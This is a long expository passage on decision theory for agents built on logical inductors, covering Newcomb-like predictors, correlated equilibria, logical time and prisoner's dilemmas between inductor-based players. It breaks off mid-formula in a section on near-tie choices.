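Other people's predictions can matter to an agent even when it has no opponent. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. A highly accurate predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

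Nozick saw two arguments that both seem valid, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates them. The first is that if the agent takes both boxes, the predictor has most likely foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent should take only the opaque box. The second is that the predictor has already acted, so the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque box contains. Philosophers still disagree about which choice is right, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) is a recent addition to the debate.

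### A market price as the predictor

In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant gives a version in which the agent's own logical inductor does the predicting. Each day the agent takes 5 or 10, as in the five-and-ten problem, but its utility is now

U_n = (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1000,

where P_n(A_n = 5) is the day's market price of the sentence "the agent takes the 5". Taking the 5 corresponds to one-boxing and taking the 10 to two-boxing. The amount taken adds at most 0.01 to the agent's utility, while the market's forecast can add up to 0.1. Dividing by 1000 keeps the utility between 0 and 1, the range for which the inductor's expected values are defined.

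The agent and its predictor use the same prices as their beliefs, so they assign the same probabilities to the agent's next move. The agent explores by the rule in the previous section, with ε = 0.01, so each action has a price of at least about 0.01.

### Why a known price acts as a constant

Suppose the price of "A_n = 5" is 0.01 today. The agent calculates

- for the 5: (5 + 100 × 0.01) / 1000 = 0.006
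- for the 10: (10 + 100 × 0.01) / 1000 = 0.011

If the price is 0.99 instead, the results are 0.104 and 0.109. At any price, the 10 comes out ahead by 0.005.

Both calculations use the same price because the agent can read it. Conditioning on an action changes an agent's probabilities only for things it is unsure about. Someone indoors who sees a passer-by with an umbrella may think rain more likely, but someone already outside learns nothing about the weather from the umbrella.

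This argument needs support because an inductor has to learn its own prices. The self-knowledge theorems provide part of that support by showing that the inductor's expectation of its current price tends to the price itself. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that expected values add up in the usual way even when the coefficients depend on the day's prices, so the term 100 · P_n(A_n = 5) can be moved outside the expected value as a fixed number could.

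These theorems concern unconditional expected values, but the agent uses conditional ones, which magnify errors. Since each action's price is about 0.01 or more, errors grow at most about a hundredfold, so if the original error tends to zero, the magnified error does too. The estimates don't need to be perfect, because the agent prefers the 10 unless it expects the forecast to be more than 0.05 higher if it takes the 5.

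The agent's action carries a little information about the price. An agent that normally takes the 10 takes the 5 only if the price of "A_n = 5" is below 0.01. Taking the 5 is therefore evidence that the price is just below 0.01 rather than just above it. The difference is far smaller than 0.05 and counts slightly against the 5.

The price of "A_n = 5" falls even if it starts high. If the price is 0.99, the agent takes the 10 and gets 0.109, and a trader who sold a share of "A_n = 5" for 99 cents keeps the money. Such sales push the price down to about 0.01, where exploration keeps it from falling further. From then on, the agent gets 0.011 on ordinary days and 0.006 on days when it explores, an average of 0.01095. An agent that took the 5 on 99 percent of days would average 0.10405, about nine and a half times as much.

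More exploration would not help, because the agent's conditional expectations are accurate, unlike in the five-and-ten problem. Every exploratory 5 yields only 0.006, which confirms them. The agent would do better with a false belief. If it never explored, an enforcer could hold the expected value of the 10 near zero, and the agent would take the 5 every day and get 0.105.

The result may surprise readers who know evidential decision theory as the theory that recommends one-boxing, which is how *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it. The usual argument for one-boxing assumes that the agent does not know the prediction, so that its choice is evidence about the contents of the box. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if the agent could do the opposite after learning the prediction, the predictor must either be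 inaccurate or not reveal its prediction. The agent can see the forecast of Garrabrant's market, but that forecast is accurate only about frequencies. A price of 0.01 correctly predicts how often the agent will take the 5, but not on which days.

### Learning by trial and error

The same thing happens to agents that do not use markets. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied agents that estimate the value of each action from the rewards it has brought. The rewards depend on both the action and the agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box equals the agent's probability of one-boxing. One-boxing pays 10 if the box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing pays 15 if it is full and 5 if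 it is empty. An agent that always one-boxes therefore gets 10 per round, and one that always two-boxes gets 5.

Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if a learning agent's estimates become accurate and it almost always picks the action with the highest estimate, any policy it settles on is strongly ratifiable. Always one-boxing is not strongly ratifiable, because an agent with a full box would get 5 more by taking both boxes. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, so the agent cannot settle on always one-boxing, even though that policy earns the highest reward.

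An agent that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing, but only because it no longer learns what two-boxing would pay. In other problems, such as Death in Damascus, requiring ratifiability does not lead to a worse policy. A traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one where he expects the traveller to be. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which is also the best policy.

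Bell and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical example. Suppose a trial randomly assigns a car to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is and treat the car the same on both, so careful driving may do better in the trial because it causes fewer accidents. But if many such cars are on the road and drivers learn that they are always careful, some drivers will cut them off, and journeys will take longer. The trial could not have detected these delays, because it changed how the car drove each day but not what other drivers expected.

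### A predictor that foresees exploration

The outcome reverses if the predictor is much stronger than the agent. Suppose it predicts even the exploratory moves, so its forecast for the 5 is close to 1 when the agent is about to take the 5 and close to 0 when the agent is about to take the 10. The agent lacks the computing power to work out this forecast before it acts, so it is unsure what the forecast is, and conditioning on its own action now changes the forecast it expects. Putting each forecast into Garrabrant's formula gives the following utilities.

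| Predictor and forecast for the 5 | Agent takes the 5 | Agent takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same beliefs as the agent, forecast 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Same beliefs as the agent, forecast 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Foresees every move, forecast 1 or 0 | 0.105 | 0.010 |

Even if the agent begins by taking the 10, it gets 0.105 each time it explores by taking the 5. Traders who bet on this result make money, the conditional prices come to reflect it, and the agent switches to the 5.

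In the second part of his post, Garrabrant writes that an agent facing such a predictor would converge to almost always taking the 10. This appears to be a slip, because he correctly says in the same sentence that the predictor rewards exploring into the 5 and punishes exploring into the 10, and the formula gives the 5 an advantage of 0.095.

The predictor's foresight need not be perfect. Suppose the agent usually takes the 10 and the predictor foresees only some of the exploratory 5s. If it foresees 10 percent of them, its forecast is about 0.1 higher on average when the agent takes the 5 than when it takes the 10. The higher forecast adds about 0.01 to the agent's utility, twice what the agent loses by taking the smaller amount. The agent would break even if the predictor foresaw just over 5 percent of the exploratory 5s.

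A stronger predictor does not pay more for the same behaviour. Let f be the share of days on which the agent takes the 5, and suppose that the average forecast matches f, as it does for both predictors. The agent's average utility is then

(5f + 10(1 − f) + 100f) / 1000 = (10 + 95f) / 1000.

An agent that takes the 5 on 99 percent of days averages 0.10405 with either predictor. But a predictor that predicts every action correctly gives the forecast-based reward only on days when the agent takes the 5, so the agent learns to associate the reward with the 5. A predictor with the agent's own beliefs gives the same reward whichever action the agent takes that day, so the agent never learns this association.

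The agent does no better against a weaker predictor than against an equal one. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes an agent that can run its inductor up to day n, while the predictor can run only to some earlier day. The agent can calculate exactly what the predictor will do, so the forecast is again a known number and the agent takes the 10. If the agent does this consistently, even the weak predictor eventually learns to expect it. In Garrabrant's problem, an agent much weaker than its predictor therefore averages about 0.104, but its average drops to about 0.011 if it gains enough computing power to match or exceed the predictor.

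Demski earlier considered letting the agent explore on days that the market can foresee. On such a day the forecast for the 5 would be close to 1, and the agent would get about 0.105 for taking it. *Predictable Exploration* notes that if the inductor already knows which action the agent will take, its conditional expectations for the other action may be meaningless. Exploring on those days also would not change the agent's choice on ordinary days, when it would still read a price of 0.01 and calculate a payoff of 0.006 for the 5 and 0.011 for the 10.

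### Whether taking the 10 is a mistake

A causal decision theorist would say that the agent is right to take the 10, because the market sets its price before the agent acts and the agent's choice can't change it. If the price is 0.01, taking the 5 yields 0.006 instead of 0.011. Evidential decision theory gives the same advice when the predictor and the agent share a belief state. With the stronger predictor, the causal theorist still recommends the 10 because the prediction came first, but the evidential agent takes the 5.

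The best-known objection to two-boxing is the question "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, accepts that evidential agents tend to be far richer in the standard Newcomb's problem, but denies that this vindicates their theory, because their success does not generalise. Garrabrant's problem supports Greene's point, since the evidential agent ends up exactly as poor as a causal one. A causal theorist can add that comparing an agent getting 0.104 with one getting 0.011 is misleading, because they face different forecasts. If two agents both face a forecast of 0.99, the one that takes the 10 is richer.

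To argue for taking the 5, suppose instead that the agent could choose its decision rule before the market sets the price. By the formula for average utility, each additional percentage point of days on which the rule takes the 5 adds 0.00095, so the agent would choose a rule that takes the 5 as often as exploration allows. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* models a predictor with accuracy α that reads the agent's policy. At α = 1 it predicts one-boxing at the same rate as the agent one-boxes, much as Garrabrant's market does, and at α = 0.5 it guesses at random. With Garrabrant's payoffs, a rule that takes the 5 does better at any accuracy above 0.525, so the forecast doesn't need to be very accurate.

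An agent that takes the 10 would therefore want to replace its own decision rule if it could. Discussing a related problem about a hidden bit, Garrabrant calls this a failure of reflective stability and regards it as a bad sign for any decision theory. If the agent rewrites its rule, the original theory no longer describes what the agent will do.

A causal theorist can accept much of this. A rule chosen before the market sets the price can influence the price, so causal reasoning also favours committing to the 5 in advance. The disagreement is about an agent that has made no such commitment and can already see the price.

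The two sides disagree about whether this agent may hold the forecast fixed while it compares its actions. Under causal decision theory it may, because the agent cannot influence the forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). On their theory, an agent that imagines switching from one-boxing to two-boxing should also imagine the prediction changing to match, because the prediction depends on the same decision procedure as the choice. In Garrabrant's problem, such an agent would compare taking the 5 at a price of 0.99 with taking the 10 at a price of 0.01. It would take the 5, because 0.104 is more than 0.011.

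But if the agent sees a price of 0.01, it has to reason about what would follow if a computation whose result it can see had given a different result. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their theory depends on reasoning about such impossibilities, but they consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. A referee who reviewed their paper for a philosophy journal thinks the theory is wrong, and explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why it has struggled to win over academic philosophers. Even if the theory is right, a logical inductor does not supply the reasoning it needs, because the inductor's conditional prices don't change a known forecast.

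Demski traces the disagreement to whether one views a decision problem from outside or from inside. Someone outside can put different agents into Garrabrant's formula and see that those that take the 5 do better. The agent inside sees a single price and has no obvious way to work out what the price would have been for a different agent. In Demski's view, the correct description of the problem changes with the amount of computing the agent has done, so neither perspective is uniquely correct. Before the agent has computed the price, it can still treat the forecast as depending on its choice of rule.

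## Players who each have their own beliefs

The predictor in Newcomb's problem has no interests of its own. In a game, every player chooses actions and tries to predict the others. Suppose each player runs its own logical inductor, so their beliefs are separate. Whether they reach some kind of equilibrium depends on what each player believes its own action reveals about the others.

### Two kinds of equilibrium

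In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table gives illustrative utilities, with driver A's first.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| A goes straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently and no player can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 2/3. Against an opponent who does this, swerving and going straight both yield an average of 14/3, or about 4.67, so neither driver has a reason to change. In this third equilibrium, the drivers crash one time in nine.

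Robert Aumann introduced a broader concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) explains it with an umpire who draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only their own action. Both players know the probabilities the umpire uses. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying while the other obeys.

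For example, the umpire might choose each of the three outcomes without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver told to go straight knows the other will swerve, so he gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A driver told to swerve knows only that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so he averages 4 by swerving and 3.5 by going straight. Both drivers therefore obey, and each averages 5, which is more than in the third Nash equilibrium.

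Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, state the condition as follows. Let ψ(s) be the probability of the joint outcome s. For every player i and every pair of that player's actions j and k,

Σ ψ(s) · [u_i(k, others' actions in s) − u_i(s)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the outcomes in which i plays j. For a driver told to swerve who considers going straight, the sum is 1/3 × (7 − 6) + 1/3 × (0 − 2) = −1/3, so the condition holds. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies it too, as the special case in which the umpire draws each player's action independently.

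### From calibrated forecasts to equilibrium

Players don't need an umpire to coordinate them if they learn from a common history. Foster and Vohra prove this for two players who play the same game repeatedly, and their result extends to more players. Each player forecasts the other's next move and plays a best response to the forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, so that a move forecast at 30 percent occurs about 30 percent of the time, the observed frequencies of joint outcomes converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

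Some reasonable ways of learning don't lead to a correlated equilibrium. In fictitious play, a rule that George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assigns each of the other's actions a probability equal to its past frequency. Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play cycles through six outcomes, staying longer at each one with every cycle. Foster and Vohra show that the frequencies of the outcomes never come close to a correlated equilibrium. The only correlated equilibrium confined to those six outcomes gives each a probability of 1/6.

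Calibration is not quite enough either, because a player may be indifferent between two actions. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one player wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose each player forecasts a 50 percent chance every round that the other will show heads, and both break the tie by playing heads on even rounds and tails on odd rounds. Their forecasts are calibrated, but the coins always match, so the same player always loses. Foster and Vohra therefore require players to break ties by a fixed rule, such as always choosing the first action on a list. A logical inductor could not keep making those forecasts, because a trader could exploit them by buying "heads" on even rounds and selling it on odd rounds.

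### Appel's argument for logical inductors

*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, a 2018 forum post by Appel, adapts a proof by Foster and Vohra. It claims that logical inductors of similar strength that play the same game every day converge to correlated equilibria of the one-shot game. Each player explores at a rate that falls to zero and otherwise takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility. Each player's inductor also prices every joint outcome, which in Chicken means pricing four sentences such as "A swerves and B goes straight".

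The proof first sorts the days by one player's prices. Appel divides the space of possible price lists into finitely many small cells. The cells overlap because traders' orders must be continuous, so a day near an edge might count as 0.7 of a day in one cell and 0.3 in the next. Two extra cells hold price lists that add up to noticeably less or more than 1. These soon stop mattering because an inductor's prices converge to proper probabilities.

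Calibration then means that the prices roughly match how often outcomes occur. If a cell is centred on a price of 0.45 for "A swerves and B goes straight", this outcome must occur on about 45 percent of the days in that cell. The error is at most the size of the cell, and Appel can make the cells as small as the proof requires.

Suppose a cell contains no price list that makes going straight the best action for A. Appel proved in a separate lemma that the days in that cell when A still goes straight make up a vanishing share of all days. The prices of actions that A takes often are accurate, and exploration stops the market from undervaluing a better action forever. So on almost all the days when A took an action, it was a best response to the prices A held.

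Finally, Appel averages over all the days on which A took the same action. With the utilities in the table, swerving is the best response whenever the probability that B swerves is below 2/3. Suppose A's prices put that probability at 60 percent on one third of the days when A swerved, and at 15 percent on the others. The average is 30 percent, which is also below 2/3. By calibration, B swerved on about 30 percent of those days. A driver who knew only this frequency would have no reason to disobey an umpire who said to swerve. If the same holds for every action and every player, the frequencies form a correlated equilibrium.

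The frequencies need not converge, but any distribution they keep returning to must be a correlated equilibrium.

### No subjective dependence

The proof's averaging step works only if A's probabilities for B's move are the same whichever action A considers. Appel calls this condition "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the limit, conditioning on a player's own move does not change that player's probabilities for the others' moves.

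The reason is a difference between two kinds of best response, which Appel describes in *Two Notions of Best Response*. A causal best response maximizes causal expected utility, with the probabilities of the other players' moves held fixed, and an evidential best response maximizes evidential expected utility. If an action is a causal best response to each of two forecasts, it is also a causal best response to any mixture of them, but the same is not true of evidential best responses.

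In Appel's counterexample, the player faces a wizard who curses them on 80 percent of even days and 50 percent of odd days. Eating a toad weakens the curse, but the player dislikes toads. Suppose a player who refuses the toad gets 1 if the wizard does nothing and 0 if cursed, while a player who eats it gets 0.9 or 0.1. On even days, eating the toad has an expected payoff of 0.26 and refusing it 0.20, so the player nearly always eats it. On odd days, both options have an expected payoff of 0.5, and the player eats it half the time.

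When all the days are pooled, the wizard cursed the player on 70 percent of the days with a toad and on about 50 percent of the days without one, so eating a toad brought an average of 0.34 and refusing it about 0.5. Eating therefore looks like a mistake, although it was never worse than refusing on any day. Pooling the days creates a dependence between the two players' moves that did not exist on even days or on odd days.

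The test for a correlated equilibrium compares the player's actions while holding the wizard's moves fixed. On the days when the player ate a toad, refusing it would have yielded 0.30 instead of 0.34. Appel's proof can use this comparison after averaging only because, within each cell, the probabilities don't depend on the player's action.

Appel expects the condition to hold for a player whose computing power is roughly equal to or greater than that of all the others, but the post assumes this without deriving it. A commenter asked whether there was a proof for any non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players. Symmetry may be where the assumption is least safe. If two players run the same program on the same inputs, they make the same move every day, including on days when they explore, so each player's move is excellent evidence about the other's. Equal strength therefore does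 not obviously imply independence, and the theorem remains conditional on independence. Where beliefs are dependent, a better fit may be the dependency equilibrium of Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, in which players maximise conditional expected utility.

### Learning from regret instead

Hart and Mas-Colell's procedure, regret matching, reaches correlated equilibrium without any forecasts. A player looks back at all the rounds in which it played its most recent action. For each alternative, it calculates how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had played the alternative in those rounds and the other players had still moved as they did. This difference, if positive, is the regret. The player switches to each alternative with a probability proportional to its regret, and otherwise repeats its last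 action.

Suppose a driver has swerved in 40 of 100 rounds of Chicken, and the other driver swerved in 30 of those 40. Swerving brought a total payoff of 30 × 6 + 10 × 2 = 200, and going straight in the same 40 rounds would have brought 30 × 7 = 210. The regret is the difference of 10 averaged over all 100 rounds, or 0.1. If the rule divides regrets by 20, a driver who has just swerved goes straight next time with probability 0.005.

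If every player follows this rule, the frequencies of joint outcomes converge to the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. The rule is far simpler than a logical inductor. Players give some chance to every action that would have done better, rather than looking for the best one. Foster and Vohra's players, and Appel's, play a best response to their forecasts except when they explore.

Hart and Mas-Colell need no assumption about subjective dependence because their players know their own payoff tables and calculate regrets with the others' moves held fixed. A logical inductor's conditional prices hold nothing fixed. But a variant of Hart and Mas-Colell's rule does assume that the players' choices in each round are independent, given the history so far. Under that assumption, it drives one player's regrets to zero however the others play. An opponent who could foresee the player's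 random choices would violate the assumption.

### A much stronger opponent

Appel's example of subjective dependence is a game of matching pennies between unequal players. The stronger player wants the coins to match. The weaker player gets 1 if they differ, a small consolation prize ε (say 0.01) if both show heads, and nothing if both show tails. The stronger player's inductor is powerful enough to calculate which action the weaker player values most, but it cannot predict exploration.

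In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads about half the time, and the weaker player averages about 0.5. In repeated play, however, the opponent matches whatever the weaker player deliberately chooses, so heads earns the weaker player 0.01 and tails earns it 0. The weaker player fools its opponent only when it explores, and the exploration rate falls to zero. It ends up showing heads nearly every day and averaging about 0.01.

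This outcome is not a correlated equilibrium. A player who is told to show heads and knows that the opponent will too would get 1 by switching to tails. The weaker player stays with heads because of what it has learned about tails. If it showed tails only while exploring, tails would always succeed, and the expected utility conditional on tails would be 1. The player would then start choosing tails deliberately, and its opponent would match those choices every time. The expected utility of tails therefore falls until it equals the 0.01 that heads brings. At that point, about one in a hundred plays of tails is a successful exploration, and the rest fail.

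The conditional prices now depend heavily on the player's own action. The opponent shows tails with probability about 0.99 given that the player shows tails, and about 0 given that the player shows heads. These probabilities are accurate, so showing heads is an evidential best response, but it is far from a causal one.

The weaker player is right that switching deliberately would not help. Exploring is its only way to randomise that its opponent cannot foresee, and it explores too rarely to gain much. Because of the assumption, the theorem may not apply whenever one player can reliably predict another's deliberate choices but not its exploration.

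### Taking turns

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so Appel's theorem would be weaker than necessary if logical inductors always reached a Nash equilibrium. Appel doubts that they always do, because in some games the only Nash equilibrium is unstable. After a small departure from such an equilibrium, each player's best response leads further away.

Appel also describes how two inductors could settle on another outcome in Chicken, in which the drivers take turns swerving. Driver A's inductor has an enforcer, like the one in the five-and-ten problem, that holds down the expected utility of swerving only on even days. Driver B's inductor has one for odd days. A therefore goes straight on even days, and B's inductor soon learns the pattern because a simple program can tell even days from odd. B then swerves on even days, and A similarly learns to swerve on odd days.

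The pattern probably continues without the traders who started it. When A explores by swerving on an even day, it gets 6, and its enforcer loses money. But B now swerves on even days, so A gets 7 by going straight and no longer needs an enforcer to choose that action. When A explores by going straight on an odd day, it crashes into B and gets 0 instead of the 2 it would get by swerving.

Over time, each driver goes straight on half the days while the other swerves. An umpire who tossed a coin to decide who goes straight would produce the same frequencies, so this is a correlated equilibrium. It matches none of the three Nash equilibria of the one-shot game but is a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Each driver averages 4.5, slightly less than the 4.67 each would get in the Nash equilibrium with random swerving.

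Appel calls the example contrived and the general argument "admittedly sketchy", and offers no proof that the pattern is stable. Even if the pattern is stable, taking turns is a mixture of Nash equilibria, because each day the drivers play one of the two equilibria in which only one driver swerves. The umpire's distribution that gave each driver an average of 5 is not such a mixture, and Appel's example does not show that inductors would reach it.

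Other results leave both possibilities open. Foster and Vohra prove that in almost every game, each correlated equilibrium is the limit of play under some calibrated forecasts, so calibration alone does not ensure that play converges to Nash equilibria. But Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, describe a learning process whose frequencies of play converge to mixtures of Nash equilibria. In their process all players respond to a single public forecast, whereas each of Appel's players uses their own.

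The example also shows how much the order of the traders can affect each player's payoff. By the same reasoning, if A's enforcer were active every day and B had none, B would learn to swerve every day. A would average 7 and B 2, and this outcome is also a correlated equilibrium. Neither the theorem nor the logical induction criterion favours one of these outcomes over the other.

### One-shot games as repeated games

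Appel's players meet every day, but many decisions arise only once. Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) argues that this difference matters less than it seems, because a reasoner can learn about a game from simpler versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. A logical inductor can calculate how these versions turn out before it has to act in the real game.

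Demski describes this with an informal notion of logical time, in which one computation comes after another if it depends on the other's result. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, imagines the rest of the game, sees that the move would lose, and chooses a different one. The imagined game comes earlier in logical time than the actual move. Two players who try to predict each other are competing to be later, which is not always wise. In Chicken, if one driver commits to going straight without predicting anything and the other driver predicts this, the other driver's best option is to swerve.

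If every game has earlier rounds in this sense, players can use strategies for repeated games in one-shot games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the repeated version, a player can use tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other's previous move. In a single game, a player could instead copy what the opponent did in a version with less time to think, and two players who both used this strategy would cooperate.

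Demski accepts Appel's result "more or less" but objects that the agents in it, though they learn from earlier games, consider only the utility of their current decision and ignore how their pattern of play affects what others learn. This gives them worse outcomes even in the current decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player told to cooperate would always gain by defecting, so the only correlated equilibrium is for both to defect, and by Appel's theorem both players end up doing so.

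Treating games as repeated has its own difficulties. By the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium of a repeated game, including one in which both players nearly always defect. Demski, following Yoav Shoham and colleagues, also points out that a good player must both learn from its opponent and teach it, and that it is hard to say what doing both at once would mean. Repeating the repeated game doesn't help, because a player that wants to restart the process must make its opponent forget the earlier rounds while remembering them itself.

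The commenter JenniferRM suggested a way around this last problem. A player could imagine many starting strategies for itself and its opponent, simulate the repeated games between them, and then use its most successful strategy in the real game, much as someone might choose tit-for-tat because it wins tournaments. JenniferRM did not think this would be close to optimal.

Another commenter, migueltorrescosta, questioned whether repetition has to bring in strategies such as tit-for-tat. The commenter suggested that players could use earlier games to improve their estimates of each other without letting their moves depend on what happened in any particular game, and so learn to play the one-shot game well. Demski replied that the learning method itself still depends on the earlier games. In Chicken, a player's learning method could have it keep going straight to see whether the other driver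 learns to swerve, which is in effect a repeated-game strategy. Dranorter agreed that the distinction between learning and strategy was unprincipled but saw some sense in it, since a player can choose to ignore part of what it could calculate about an opponent.

A harder question from dranorter is whether the players would agree on which games count as earlier. Both players in a physically repeated game remember the same previous round, but in a one-shot game each has to imagine the earlier rounds, and nothing ensures that they imagine the same ones. One player might copy what its opponent would do with half the thinking time, while the opponent looks at versions with a tenth of it, or at a different game it considers similar. One player might then defect to punish a move that the other never considered. Demski's argument does not supply a common sequence of games, and the players might lack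 the ability or the incentive to settle on one.

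## Players who share one set of beliefs

Dranorter worried that two players might imagine different earlier games. If both consult the same logical inductor, they at least see the same prices and draw on the same record. This doesn't necessarily make cooperation easy, because they can still follow different decision rules. Even with the same rule, they can explore on different days, and the timing of exploration matters a lot in the prisoner's dilemma.

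The examples below use these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Each player starts with 1, loses 1 by cooperating, and gains 3 if the other player cooperates. Cooperating therefore raises a player's expected payoff only if it goes with a rise of more than 1/3 in the chance that the other cooperates. The calculations with these payoffs are illustrations and do not come from the literature.

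### An opponent that tries to imitate the agent

Garrabrant considers an inductor-based agent whose opponent is about equally powerful and tries to imitate it. Suppose both start out cooperating, and the agent occasionally explores by defecting. A result by Garrabrant and colleagues on unpredictable sequences implies that the opponent can learn that the agent explores on 1 percent of days, but not which days. The opponent therefore cooperates on those days too, and the agent gets 4 instead of 3.

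The agent therefore learns to defect. The opponent notices and defects more and more often too, so the agent loses far more than it gained by defecting. But the agent does not connect the loss with its own choice, because each day the opponent's forecast was the same whichever action the agent took.

Suppose the opponent cooperates with a probability equal to the day's price of "the agent cooperates". At a price of 0.99, the agent expects 2.97 from cooperating and 3.97 from defecting. At a price of 0.01, it expects 0.03 from cooperating and 1.03 from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 at every price, just as taking the 10 was always better when the predictor used the agent's own beliefs. The agent therefore cooperates only when it explores, and it averages 1.02 a day. If it cooperated on 99 percent of days, it would average 2.98.

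*Predictable Exploration* describes a more generous imitator, NicerBot, which cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. The small bonus is meant to lead two NicerBots to full cooperation. Demski notes that inductor-based agents will still defect against NicerBot, whether they use evidential or causal expected utility.

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* points out another weakness of NicerBot, which is that it is not a best response to itself. With a bonus of 0.01, a player who cooperates 99 percent of the time still gets full cooperation from NicerBot and averages 3.01, compared with 3 for cooperating every time.

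The same post proposes a player that receives a string of accurate predictions. The first letter is drawn at random from the opponent's probabilities of cooperating and defecting, the second is the opponent's prediction of the player, and so on. ProbabilisticFairBot copies the first letter, or cooperates if the string is empty. When it plays itself, the process starts from an empty string, so the first move is to cooperate. The next move copies the first, and both players cooperate with probability 1. ProbabilisticFairBot can't be exploited, because it never cooperates more often than its opponent.

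A commenter doubted that real agents could use this scheme. Without an oracle to supply the predictions, the agents would have to work out for themselves what the endless exchange of predictions leads to. They would also need to rule out opponents that copy faithfully when the string is finite and defect when it is infinite. The commenter thought this would require a proof about each other's programs, which the agents could then use to cooperate directly. The post leaves open how to get logical inductors to cooperate through their own predictions.

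### When both players run the same rule

When the opponent is a second copy of the agent, both players have the same inductor and the same decision rule. On any day when the prices clearly favour one action, both choose it, so their deliberate moves always match.

This helps the players less than one might expect, because the traders can read the prices too. If the traders can determine that both players intend to cooperate today, then a player who defects must be exploring. The market's estimate of the payoff from defecting is therefore an estimate for *exploratory* defections, and their payoff depends on whether the other player explores in the same way at the same time.

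Let q be the probability that, when one player makes an exploratory move, the other makes the same one. Starting from mutual cooperation, an exploratory defection yields 1 with probability q and 4 otherwise, an average of 4 − 3q, compared with about 3 for cooperating. Starting from mutual defection, an exploratory cooperation yields 3 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of 3q, compared with about 1 for defecting.

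| q | Defecting, when both usually cooperate (compare with 3) | Cooperating, when both usually defect (compare with 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 3.40 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Cooperation does better in both comparisons only if q exceeds 1/3. When players explore independently on 1 percent of days, q is 0.01 and they learn to defect. If they explore on the same days instead, q is 1 and they learn to cooperate, even if they begin by defecting.

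Sharing an inductor doesn't determine q. Under Garrabrant's exploration rule, a player takes an action when the price of the sentence "this player takes this action" falls below ε. If "player 1 defects" and "player 2 defects" are separate sentences with separate prices, the two players may explore on different days, and the market's prices will come to reflect how often their explorations coincide. But if the players are the same program with the same input, both sentences describe a single computation, so q is 1. Even a small difference in their inputs, such as a player number, can allow q to be less than 1.

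The threshold also depends on the payoffs. Heighn's *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a version by Yudkowsky and Soares in which an agent plays against a twin in a separate room who reasons the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating costs $1,000 and the other's cooperation is worth $1,000,000, so q needs to exceed only 1/1,000. Independent exploration at a rate of 1 percent would be enough.

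In other games the two comparisons have different thresholds. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4, cooperation survives exploratory defections only if q exceeds 1/2, but players who start by defecting abandon defection once q exceeds 1/3. With q at 0.4, neither cooperation nor defection lasts. If instead a lone defector gets 4 and mutual defection gives each player 2, the thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. With q at 0.6, players then continue with whichever action they started with.

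### Days when the choice is nearly a tie

These comparisons assume that traders can predict the players' deliberate moves. They cannot when the two actions have almost equal expected utilities, just as they could not predict whether the price of the self-referential sentence would be above or below 0.8. On such days the shared decision rule does matter, because one player's defection is evidence that the other has also chosen to defect.

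Suppose the players explore by defecting on 1 percent of days each, independently, and both deliberately defect on a further share s of days that traders cannot predict. A defection then pays on average about

(4 × 0.01 + 1 × s) / (0.01 + s),

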